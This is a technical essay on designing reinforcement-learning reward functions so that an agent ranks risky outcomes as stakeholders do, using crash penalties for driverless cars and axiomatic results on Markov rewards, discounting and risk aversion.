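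*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The collisions are in a sensible order, but the penalties are far too small to be the only restraint on the car. If we count only these final rewards, and staying parked returns 0, driving has the higher expected return until the chance of hitting a vehicle reaches 25/35, or 5 in 7. For hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the threshold is 25/40, or 5 in 8. The paper is about controlling the risk of rare events, so the reward function may not be the only thing restraining the car.

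*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) fixes one fault of earlier rewards. It scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds, and a collision, or leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre, replaces the whole return for the chunk with −5. A car therefore cannot keep the points it earned just before crashing, and a certain crash ranks below standing still in a safe place. But driving can still rank above standing still when the risk of a crash is high. If progress earns at most 1 point per step, a perfect chunk returns about 27.5 after discounting, and driving ties with standing still at a crash probability of 27.5/32.5, or about 85%. A crash also forfeits all later rewards, which would lower the threshold to about 26% per chunk if the car would otherwise drive perfectly forever.

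Other designs set the balance with adjustable weights. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has separate final rewards for success, crashing and leaving the road, on top of rewards for distance and speed. *How to Brake?* (2025), on emergency braking, uses weights to balance collisions, risk and smoothness. A designer could choose such weights to match a stated crash threshold, as long as the calculation includes all the rewards the car receives along the way.

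In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) draw the crash weight at random. Their agents learn by driving among copies of themselves, and the penalty for hitting another vehicle is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 20 metres per second, the penalty can be anything from 0 to 3. C is randomised to fill the simulated roads with a variety of drivers, including some that give collisions little weight. Since the model receives C as an input, its users can set how much a crash counts, but only within the range used in training.

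## How can a designer detect a misranking and correct the values?

Choosing a crash penalty also sets a crash threshold, but few of the published driving rewards seem to have been derived from one. A designer can instead ask the stakeholder for the threshold first, then use the same equation to solve for the penalty.

### From an answer to a reward

Knox and colleagues describe a procedure that suits many tasks besides driving. The designer chooses a default outcome that the agent can reach with certainty, often by doing nothing, and then chooses one good and one bad result that could follow from departing from it. In a video game, the default might be to finish the level at once. A player who goes after extra points instead may finish with a higher score or run out of time and die. The stakeholder then says what probability of the good result would make the gamble as attractive as the default.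 Decision analysts call this question a standard gamble.

For the car, the default is staying parked, and the two results of setting out are arriving and crashing. Few passengers could name their threshold outright, but they can answer a series of choices. Suppose a passenger would stay at home if the chance of a crash were 1 in 1,000 and set out if it were 1 in 100,000. The designer tries values in between. At 1 in 10,000 the passenger stays, at 1 in 50,000 they go, and at 1 in 20,000 they can't decide. That is the crash threshold, q. Solving the threshold equation for the return of a crash gives

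crash = parked − (success − parked) × (1 − q)/q.

With 10 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, the crash must return −10 × 19,999, or −199,990.

This is the return of the whole trajectory, so the designer has to work out the reward for the crash itself. Suppose the car gets 12 for arriving and −0.1 for each minute on the road. A 20-minute trip then returns 10, as it should. A car that crashes halfway has already lost 1 point, so the crash needs a reward of −199,989. The parked car must also return 0, which it won't if the time penalty applies while it is parked.

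One answer fixes one value, and a second question can test the others. Under these rewards, ten extra minutes lower the return by 1 point, and a crash in place of an arrival lowers it by 200,000. The agent will therefore take a route that is ten minutes longer if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 200,000. If the passenger finds that excessive, the penalty per minute is the most likely cause, since the designer made it up. The designer can raise it to 0.5 and raise the reward for arriving to 20, which keeps the return of a 20-minute trip at 10. Changing the crash reward to −199,985 then keeps the threshold at 1 in 20,000. With these values, the agent will take the longer route only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 40,000. Some people's answers will not fit any set of values.

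People other than the passenger are also at risk. Knox and colleagues count pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators among the stakeholders of a driverless car, and a passenger in a hurry may accept a risk on behalf of these groups that they would refuse.

### Very small probabilities

Knox and colleagues note that people find it hard to score trajectories consistently with utility theory, though they can sometimes easily say which of two is better. This is a good reason to ask for choices instead of scores, but asking for choices doesn't help much when they involve a chance of 1 in 20,000. Psychologists have found that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them too much weight, and any such error ends up in the reward function. If a passenger says 1 in 2,000 but would say 1 in 20,000 on reflection, the designer will set a penalty of −19,990, about a tenth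 of what it should be.

It may help to put the question in familiar units. For someone who makes two trips a day, a crash every 20,000 trips is a crash every 27 years. A crash every 200,000 trips is one every 274 years, which is easier to picture as one crash a year among 274 commuters. However, a person may answer differently about decades of commuting than about tomorrow's trip, so the designer has to decide which answer the reward function should reflect.

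Another way is to value the severe outcome in steps, so that no question involves a tiny probability. Suppose the passenger would risk a dented bumper on up to 1 trip in 100 before preferring to stay at home. The dent then has a return of −990. Next, the designer asks the passenger to choose between a certain dent and a gamble that ends in either a safe arrival or a serious crash. If the passenger is indifferent when the chance of a crash is 1 in 200, then −990 = 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × crash, and the crash again has a return of −199,990. However, errors multiply across the steps. If both of the passenger's probabilities are twice what they should be, the crash penalty comes out about four times too small.

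A designer could also watch what people do. Knox and colleagues warn that survey answers about a passenger's experience are biased, and suggest looking at behaviour instead, such as whether the passenger uses the service again. For crash risk, the designer might record who still drives to work in heavy snow. But a driver who sets out may have misjudged the danger, in which case the choice is poor evidence of the risk they would knowingly accept.

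### Thresholds from the law and from money

The law offers a rough substitute for individual answers. Knox and colleagues place society's tolerance for crashes between the crash rates of sober and drunk teenage drivers. They estimate that the strictest published reward function would favour driving at up to 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, or about one collision per kilometre. The drunk teenager's rate is therefore roughly one per 2,000 km, and removing their factor of 37 for alcohol gives roughly one per 74,000 km for the sober teenager. On a 10 km trip with a return of 10 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, these rates imply crash returns of about −2,000 and −74,000. The passenger who would accept one crash in 20,000 trips, or 200,000 km, is stricter than either. This range is too wide to settle the penalty, but it rules out −50.

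Regulators in California also require driverless car companies to report every collision and how far their cars travel per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A company can improve one figure at the expense of the other, since a cautious safety driver who takes over often will prevent collisions. Neither figure accounts for how difficult the driving was, and requiring companies to report a rate does not set an acceptable one.

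Knox and colleagues also suggest using money as the unit of reward. The return of a trajectory would be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over all stakeholders. A designer could then add the costs of fuel, repairs, delays and injuries without tuning any weights. The researchers had not seen anyone use such a reward function for driving, but were surprised by how many of the necessary prices already exist.

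The most important of these is the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current American figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes. The department also publishes values for travel time, which could supply the penalty per minute.

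Suppose a trip is worth $20 more to the passenger than staying at home, one crash in 200 kills someone, and the average crash costs another $30,000 in injuries and repairs. Using the official figure of $14.2 million per death, an average crash costs $14.2 million/200 + $30,000, or $101,000, so the crash threshold is 20/101,020, or about 1 in 5,000. The designer gets this threshold without asking anyone about small probabilities, although the people whose choices the official figure is based on had to weigh them.

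Using prices to set the values has its own problems. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward function with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs counts the damage to the car twice. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, lost time and even prison, which have no obvious common price. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a designer who measured it separately in each neighbourhood would produce a car that takes more risks in poor ones. The value of a statistical life applies to small changes in risk, so it does not imply that anyone would accept certain death for $14.2 million.

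### Scoring a whole ranking

The standard gamble tests one comparison at a time. To check many at once, Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories or lotteries with the ranking by expected return. It is a version of Kendall's tau-b, a measure of rank correlation from 1945:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P counts the pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q counts those they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only for the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means a complete reversal.

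In the crash example, the person and the reward function rank one of the six pairs differently, the drive with a 10% chance of crashing versus staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the designer lowers the value of a crash to −90, the risky drive ties with staying parked and the score is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. At −91, all six pairs agree and the score is 1.

A perfect score may therefore be weak evidence that the values are right. At −91 the crash threshold is still about 1 in 10, but the passenger in the earlier example wanted 1 in 20,000. The score doesn't reflect this difference because the set contains no drive with a crash risk between those two figures. To check attitudes to risk, a designer has to include such drives, especially some with a risk close to the stakeholder's threshold.

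The score also gives every pair the same weight. If the reward function had the risky drive in the right place but ranked staying parked above arriving safely, the score would again be 0.67. In a longer list, a single reversal barely changes the score. Twelve items make 66 pairs, and reversing one pair lowers the score only to 0.97, whether that pair involves a crash or two safe arrivals a minute apart. Knox and colleagues point out that a mismatch on a single pair proves that there is a flaw but does not show how serious it is, unless the person strongly prefers one of the options. As a precaution, the designer should list separately the comparisons that the reward function must get right and reject it if it fails any of them, whatever its overall score.

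A designer can calculate the score without training an agent, whereas trial and error requires a new round of training for every revision. Other measures of reward quality need a correct reward function for comparison, and a designer who had one would not need the measure.

### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, using a version of the small grid in which an agent has to find food and water. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and chose which of two reward functions better reflected the expert's preferences. A choice counted as correct if agents trained with that reward function did better at the task. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a chart comparing the two rankings. They also rated the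 work as less demanding when they had the score.

These improvements are large for such a small group, but the choices were starker than they may have looked to the participants. Performance was the number of time steps, out of 200, in which the agent was not hungry. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents averaged fewer than two such steps with the worse function and about 30 to 50 with the better one. The study therefore shows that the score helps people avoid reward functions that fail almost completely, but not whether it would help them choose between two reasonable ones.

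Two other features limit what the study can show about risk. The researchers produced the "expert" ranking by counting the steps without hunger in each trajectory, not by asking a person. Although the definition of the score allows for lotteries, all 12 items were single trajectories. A reward function could therefore have scored 1 and still misranked every gamble in the crash example.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad between two flags, and picked the better landing in each pair. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to match these preferences. All eleven could see each trajectory's return, and six could also see the score. Agents trained with the final reward functions from those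 six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its true size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The comparisons were again between single trajectories.

Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also built a version of the score that a computer can maximise directly. It replaces each agreement or disagreement with a smooth function of the gap between the two returns. The function levels off when the gap is large, which makes the method less sensitive to mistaken labels. This may be a disadvantage for rare disasters, because a pair that the reward function ranks wrongly by a wide margin falls on the flat part of the curve and has little influence on the next adjustment.

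It is also unclear how many comparisons a designer needs. In the food-and-water grid, scores from 12 trajectories had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and 25 trajectories raised it to 0.93. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the score on a racing game with a set of 400 preferences, and found that it reliably predicted which reward functions would produce preferred drivers only when enough preferences were used. The project collected only ten preferences per round, for at most four rounds, during its own design process, so the score would probably have been of little use there. Ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 comparisons, which may partly explain the better result in the grid, though a grid is also far simpler than a race.

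### The parked car and the world without the agent

A parked car is a convenient default for setting values because its outcome is certain. Deciding whether to deploy the car requires a different comparison, because the passenger may not stay at home without it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's performance with the baseline value, which is the expected return if the world starts in its present state and nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this baseline is detrimental.

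Baseline value is an average over everything that might happen without the agent, including what people would do for themselves. Suppose the passenger would otherwise drive, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing. If arriving is worth 10 and a crash is worth −199,990, the baseline value is 10 − 200,000/100,000, or 8. A driverless car that crashes once in 50,000 trips has an expected return of 6, which is better than a parked car but worse for this passenger than driving. If the passenger instead needs urgent medicine and has no other way to get it, the baseline value may be well below 0, and a riskier drive would still be an improvement.

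Marklund and colleagues measure how far performance has fallen from baseline value towards a second reference point, orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, such a course of events might leave randomly arranged blocks where a player's city used to be. The second reference point lets them distinguish catastrophes from smaller harms that also fall below the baseline, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

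Baseline value cannot replace the standard gamble, because it is itself an expected return. If the designer leaves the crash at −50, the passenger's own driving has a baseline value of 9.9994, and a driverless car that crashes ten times as often scores 9.994. If each minute saved is worth 0.1 points, a time saving of a few seconds would be enough to lift the car above the baseline.

### Why a correct penalty is hard to train on

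Once the designer has the right penalty, the learning algorithm may not be able to use it. If the algorithm clips rewards, a crash at −199,990 may count no more than a missed turn. The designer can avoid this by dividing every reward by 200,000, which leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. But this makes a crash worth about −1 and an arrival 0.00005, and the algorithm may fail to distinguish such a small reward from the errors in its estimates.

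Crashes are also so rare that the average return over practice trips can be misleading. Suppose the car crashes once in 40,000 trips, half as often as the passenger would tolerate. Its expected return is 10 − 200,000/40,000, or 5. In 1,000 practice trips there is a 97.5% chance that it never crashes, and the average return is then 10, as if there were no penalty. If it crashes once, the average is −190, and driving looks far worse than staying parked.

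More practice improves the estimate, but slowly. Individual returns have a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the designer needs a million trips to estimate the average with a standard error of 1. An agent in training keeps changing its policy, so it never makes a million trips with the same one. The wrong penalty of −50 for a crash is far easier to learn from, because the standard deviation is only 0.3 and 1,000 trips give a standard error of about 0.01.

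When a crash occurs, the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused it. Muslimani and colleagues note that current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals, which is why designers add more frequent rewards, such as for progress or keeping to the lane. These extra rewards can bring back the misranking the designer just removed.

A simulator can reduce the problem by staging dangerous situations more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight. If black ice appears 1,000 times as often as it does in reality, a crash on it counts for a thousandth of the full penalty, or about −200, and the agent experiences enough crashes to learn from them. If the designer trains with a softened penalty instead, Knox recommends plotting the true return next to the return used in training to check whether one rises while the other falls.

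The final check can use crash counts instead of average returns. If a trained policy completes 60,000 simulated trips without a crash, the designer can be about 95% confident that it crashes less than once in 20,000 trips, provided the simulated trips resemble the real ones.

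## When can any reward function reproduce a stakeholder's ranking of lotteries?

A designer can solve for the right crash penalty only if some set of rewards fits the stakeholder's answers. For such rewards to exist, the stakeholder must rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function over trajectories, which the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee. That utility function must also split into rewards for single steps, because a return is a sum of rewards and a Markov reward depends only on the current transition. Some preferences satisfy all four axioms but have no utility function that splits this way.

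### A preference that no sum of rewards can express

A passenger takes a driverless car to a lake and back. One road goes through the forest and another along the valley, and the passenger wants to see both. A trip using both roads, in either order, is worth 1, and a trip using the same road twice is worth 0. The passenger ranks lotteries over trips by their average value, so the four axioms hold.

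No Markov reward can express this passenger's preference if the car's state at the lake does not record how it got there. The valley road home must give more reward than the forest road if the car came through the forest, and less if it came along the valley. But the reward for each road home is the same in both cases, so it cannot meet both conditions. Bowling and colleagues analyse a simpler version of this problem, in which the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two states. Skalse and Abate mention the opposite task, always going in the same direction, which no Markov reward can express either.

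A reward that depends on the past can fit the passenger. If h is the trajectory so far and h·t is the same trajectory with the transition t added, the designer can pay the change in utility at each step:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The drive out then gets a reward of 0, and the drive home gets 1 if it uses the other road. Bowling and colleagues point out that this works for any preferences that satisfy the four axioms. But computing the reward may require a memory of everything that has happened, which a real agent or designer may not have.

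All of this assumes that the stakeholder cares only about what actually happens. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A car in an open car park and a car behind a locked gate may both stay where they are all day, but only the first follows the instruction. In a known environment, the designer can list the places with no way back and penalise the car for entering them, but Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function does this correctly in every environment.

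### The temporal indifference axiom

Bowling and colleagues identify the condition that makes a utility function split. Let A and B be any two lotteries over finite trajectories, and let t·A be the lottery in which the transition t happens first and A follows. A function γ assigns each transition a number from 0 to 1. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for all A, B and t

1/(γ(t) + 1) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) · B ~ 1/(γ(t) + 1) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1) · A,

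where the fractions are probabilities and ~ means that the stakeholder is indifferent. In terms of utility, the gap between t·A and t·B must be γ(t) times the gap between A and B.

The axiom is easiest to follow when γ(t) is 1, which makes every probability one half. Let t be a ten-minute wait at a level crossing, A a 20-minute drive and B a 60-minute drive. In one lottery, the car either waits and then takes A, or takes B without waiting, so the journey takes 30 or 60 minutes. In the other, it either waits and then takes B, or takes A without waiting, so the journey takes 70 or 20 minutes. Both lotteries have the same chance of a wait and of each drive, and differ only in which drive the wait delays. With a reward of −1 per minute, both have an expected return of −45, so the agent is indifferent, as the axiom requires.

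A passenger whose train leaves in 65 minutes prefers the first lottery, which always gets them there in time, to the second, which makes them miss the train half the time. If the car's state leaves out the clock, no reward function fits this passenger under any discount. Without the wait, both drives catch the train, so the gap in value between them is zero. Discounting multiplies that gap by γ(t), so it stays zero with the wait, but for the passenger it becomes the full value of catching the train. Adding the clock to the state solves the problem, because a drive that starts ten minutes later then counts as a different trajectory.

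The theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every transition t and every continuation h, where the empty trajectory has a utility of 0 and the stakeholder ranks lotteries by the average of u. One direction of the proof takes only a few lines. The four axioms supply u, and r(t) is defined as the utility of t on its own. Setting A to h and B to the empty trajectory in the axiom, and multiplying by γ(t) + 1, gives u(t·h) + γ(t) · 0 = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h). The other direction is the same algebra in reverse.

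The preferences determine the discount γ(t) as well as the rewards. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the return is a plain sum. If γ(t) is a constant below 1, the return is the usual discounted sum. A transition with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode.

Bowling and colleagues extend the result to endless tasks by comparing what two policies have produced after each number of steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the stakeholder always finds its results at least as good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the preference may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles. The paper also says that rewards have historically been used more because computers can work with them easily than because of how much they can express.

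Abel and colleagues conclude from the theorem that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms. For example, a designer who writes "−1 per minute" assumes, probably without having thought about it, that the passenger doesn't mind which drive gets delayed at the level crossing.

### Weaker conditions and a multiplier on the future

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a condition that is easier to interpret. They call preferences memoryless if the past never affects how the stakeholder ranks what comes next. Formally, if τ is a trajectory that ends in some state and L and M are lotteries that start there, the stakeholder finds τ·L at least as good as τ·M exactly when they find L at least as good as M. The preferences of the passenger at the lake violate this condition, because which road they prefer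 to take home depends on which road they took to get there.

Memoryless preferences that satisfy the four axioms have a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h),

where m(t) is a positive multiplier. Each transition therefore has two numbers, a reward and a factor that scales everything afterwards. Unlike a discount, the factor can exceed 1. For example, picking up a second passenger might double the importance of the rest of the trip, so that m(t) = 2. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom without the upper limit of 1 on γ(t).

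Memoryless preferences can still favour a journey whose legs are each worse on their own. For example, a scenic first leg might earn 1 but send the passenger to sleep, so that everything afterwards counts for a tenth as much. A dull first leg earns 0 and leaves the passenger awake. The second leg is worth 10 if scenic and 5 if dull. Two scenic legs are then worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while two dull legs are worth 0 + 5 = 5.

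Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule this out by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom called additivity. The axiom concerns two lotteries that each have probability p of beginning with the same trajectory. Replacing that opening in both lotteries with another that ends in the same state must not change which lottery the stakeholder prefers, whatever the lotteries' other branches contain. Additivity makes every multiplier equal to 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards.

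| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of transition t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) · u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t) · u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a multiplier that varies with the state and action. His seven axioms apply to pairs of a starting state and a policy, rather than to trajectories. He argues that a trajectory that nearly ended in disaster is hard to judge because it doesn't show what the agent would have done if the disaster had happened. His central axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that if several plans begin with the same action, the agent ranks them in the same order just before and just after taking it. The multiplier can exceed 1 as long as the distant future eventually stops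 mattering.

Pitis illustrates the need for a varying multiplier with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that change paths. None of the seven utilities seems irrational. But when Pitis works through the example with one fixed discount factor, the rewards that fit the high path and the four mixed routes give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs with every fixed discount factor, but a varying multiplier fits all seven routes.

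A fixed discount factor may still be enough for an engineer who needs only the best policy. Pitis proves that some reward function with a fixed discount factor below 1 gives the best policy its true utility. That reward function may give other policies the wrong value, which matters if training produces one of them.

The result also depends on which lotteries the axioms cover. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness from outside the agent, and again derives a reward and a discount that vary with the state and action. The agent can therefore still value randomness in its own choices. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for such randomness to encourage exploration, and this bonus would violate independence if the axiom also covered the agent's own randomness.

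If the designer's software accepts only ordinary rewards, the designer can convert the multipliers into ordinary rewards by storing their running product in the state and scaling each reward by it. In the example with the second passenger, every reward after the pick-up is twice as large. Bowling and colleagues handle discounts in the same way when a designer supplies rewards to a separate agent.

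### How discounting alone can reverse a ranking

Engineers often set one discount factor for the whole task, partly to help the agent learn. If the stakeholder doesn't discount, the discount factor can reverse a ranking even when every reward is correct.

Skipping a brake inspection might earn 4 points now and carry a 10% chance of an accident worth −50 a hundred steps later. Without discounting, skipping is worth 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1, less than the 0 for inspecting the brakes, so the agent inspects them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the accident counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its value, and skipping is worth 4 − 0.1 × 18.3, or about +2.2. The agent skips the inspection at any discount factor below about 0.9978.

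A larger penalty does not solve the problem in general. Raising it from 50 to about 137 cancels the discount for an accident 100 steps away, but an accident after 10 steps would then count as −124, about two and a half times the intended 50, and one after 300 steps as only −7. The designer could include the time step in the state and make the penalty grow at the same rate that the discount shrinks it, but this would also undo any benefit the discount had for learning.

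The discounted answer is correct only when the discount factor stands for a real chance that the task ends, an interpretation that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note. A factor of 0.99 means a 1% chance of ending at each step, so the car would have a 37% chance of still being in service after 100 steps. If the designer expects cars to leave service at that rate, and the 10% applies only to cars that remain, skipping the inspection is worth +2.2. If the 10% already allows for cars that leave early, the designer has counted that possibility twice.

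### Risk aversion about the return itself

Skalse and Abate suggest that we might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability, although the second averages 5.5. Expected-utility theory usually represents such a preference with a concave function of the amount earned, such as the square root, where each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. The designer has a reward function R₁, which gives each trajectory a return G₁, and wants another reward function R₂ whose return G₂ is always the square root of G₁.

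Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible under broad conditions. Fix the states, the actions and a discount factor of at least 0.5 (and below 1). If two reward functions put all infinite sequences of state–action pairs in the same order, then there are numbers a and b, with b positive, such that

G₁(ξ) = b · G₂(ξ) + a

for every sequence ξ. The two reward functions therefore rank all lotteries identically too. The square root keeps trajectories in the same order but is not a straight-line function, so it cannot be the return of any Markov reward on the same states and actions, unless the original reward is trivial. Skalse and Abate show that this also rules out the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions.

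The theorem does not apply to the crash example, because it requires the two reward functions to rank every conceivable sequence the same way, including sequences that could never happen on a road. In that example, values of −50 and −99,990 for a crash put the three real outcomes in the same order but lead to different choices between lotteries. The two reward functions disagree, however, about a crash followed by six safe arrivals. Ignoring discounting, that sequence returns 10 with the milder penalty and −99,930 with the severe one, so only the milder penalty ranks it above staying parked.

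#### Why the theorem holds

The discounted count of a state–action pair is the number of times it occurs in a sequence, with the first step weighted by 1, the second by γ, the third by γ², and so on. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. The counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so every sequence corresponds to a point in a simplex, which is a line segment for two pairs, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner corresponds to a sequence that repeats one pair forever.

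Sequences that use only two pairs lie on the edge between two corners. If γ is at least 0.5, they fill the whole edge. With γ = 0.5, choosing one of the two pairs at each step is like choosing the binary digits of a number, and every number in the range has a binary expansion. With γ = 0.4, the sequences leave gaps. For example, no sequence gives a count of 0.8, because a pair that occurs at the first step has a count of at least 1, and a pair that occurs only later has a count of at most 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 0.67.

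The points with the same return under R₁ as the centre of the simplex form a flat slice, which cuts the edges at enough points to determine its position. Because the edges have no gaps, each of these crossing points is a real sequence. These sequences tie under R₁, so they must also tie under R₂, because both reward functions give the same order. The two reward functions therefore have the same slice. Two linear functions that share this slice can differ within the simplex only by a scale factor and a constant, and the scale factor is positive because they rank sequences in the same direction.

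Skalse and Abate leave open whether the discount factor has to be at least 0.5, though engineers almost always use a higher one. Some lower limit is necessary. With γ = 0.1 and possible rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 at each step, the first step at which two sequences differ decides which has the higher return, because all later steps can add at most about 0.11. Changing the middle reward from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore leaves every comparison between sequences unchanged. But it can change how lotteries are ranked. If all later rewards are 0, a certain 0.5 ties with an even chance of 0 or 1, while a certain 0.6 beats that lottery.

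#### Why the choice depends on the past

An agent with square-root utility that has earned nothing so far prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, because √5 is about 2.24 and the average of √11 and √0 is about 1.66. If it has already earned 100, it prefers the gamble, because √105 is about 10.25 and the average of √111 and √100 is about 10.27. The agent switches to the gamble when its earlier earnings pass 10.125.

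An agent that maximises a Markov reward does not need this distinction, because it always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. If the state omits past earnings, the same choice is best whatever the agent has earned. The square root also violates memorylessness, because adding 100 points at the start reverses the preference, so multipliers cannot help either.

Exponential utility is different. With u = 1 − e^(−αG), where α is a positive number and the return G is an undiscounted sum, past earnings scale the utility of every future lottery by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. If α is 0.1, the certain 5 has a utility of about 0.39 and the gamble about 0.33, and the certain 5 wins whether the agent starts with 0 or 100. A little algebra puts this utility into the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe:

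u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−αr(t))) + e^(−αr(t)) · u(h).

The multiplier is e^(−αr(t)), which is at most 1 when rewards are never negative. In that case, exponential utility also satisfies the axiom of Bowling and colleagues. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes a fixed discount factor. But the multipliers can become extreme. With α = 0.1, an agent that has earned 100 scales all later rewards by about 0.00005.

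Abel and colleagues attribute the exclusion of risk-sensitive goals to the independence axiom, and also cite Skalse and Abate. The independence axiom is a separate obstacle from the requirement that utility can be split into steps. Someone who ranks lotteries by the average square root of the return satisfies all four basic axioms, including independence, and fails only that requirement.

### Adding the running total to the state

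One solution is to include the agent's total earnings in the state. The designer gives no reward until the end, then a reward equal to the square root of the total. The expected return is then the expected square root of the total, so the reward function ranks lotteries as the stakeholder does. The agent can also act as the stakeholder wants, taking the certain 5 when its total is 0 and the gamble when its total is 100.

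If a single reward at the end makes learning too slow, the designer can instead give a reward at each step equal to the increase in the square root of the total. Earning 5 points then gives a reward of about 2.24 when the total was 0, and about 0.25 when it was 100. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total. If the original return is discounted, the state must also record how many steps have passed, and the agent must add up the new rewards without discounting them again.

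This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which compares reward functions on the same set of states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise suggest adding past information to the state when a goal does not give memoryless preferences. The same method helps the passenger at the lake, where the state needs to record only which road the car took on the way out.

The main drawback is a larger state space. If the total can take 1,000 values, there may be up to 1,000 times as many states, and the agent has to learn how its experience at one total applies to others. In a more general construction, Pitis treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences over what to do next. Even in a finite environment, this can produce uncountably many states.

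The designer could even include the entire history in the state. Any utility function over trajectories would then split into rewards, but the agent would never be in the same state twice during a trip and would have little repeated experience to learn from. Whether a Markov reward can express a stakeholder's preference therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

Enlarging the state does not let a reward function reproduce every cautious objective. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. The objective is the average total minus a penalty for its variance, a measure of how widely the total is spread. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 points per unit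 of variance, choosing the opposite is better. They attribute the difficulty to temporal indifference and propose enlarging the state. Once the state records the first reward, a Markov reward can make this policy the best one. But an average minus a variance penalty also violates independence and is not the average of any utility function, so a reward function on the larger state would still not reproduce the whole ranking.

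### Attaching utilities to final outcomes

The designer does not need a running total if every outcome that matters ends in a different state. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where each branch leads to its own endpoint and the agent receives no more reward once it gets there. Only one route leads to each endpoint, so the designer can set that route's return to any number.

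This is enough for the crash example, because arriving, staying parked and crashing are three distinct endings. The designer can set the reward at each ending to that ending's utility, and all earlier rewards to zero. This works for any passenger whose preferences satisfy the four axioms and who cares only about how the trip ends.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that if a stakeholder cares only about where a trajectory starts and ends, the trajectory's utility is Φ(end) − Φ(start), where Φ assigns a number to each state. They give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to gymnastics, where the performance itself matters. The utility has the same form as undiscounted potential-based shaping, except that here the difference in Φ is the entire reward.

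Most car passengers also care about the journey. A 20-minute drive and a 60-minute drive can both end at the station, so the final state must include the elapsed time to distinguish them. If a passenger wants to avoid sudden braking, it must also include the number of sudden stops. The more the passenger cares about, the more the final state resembles a record of the whole trip.

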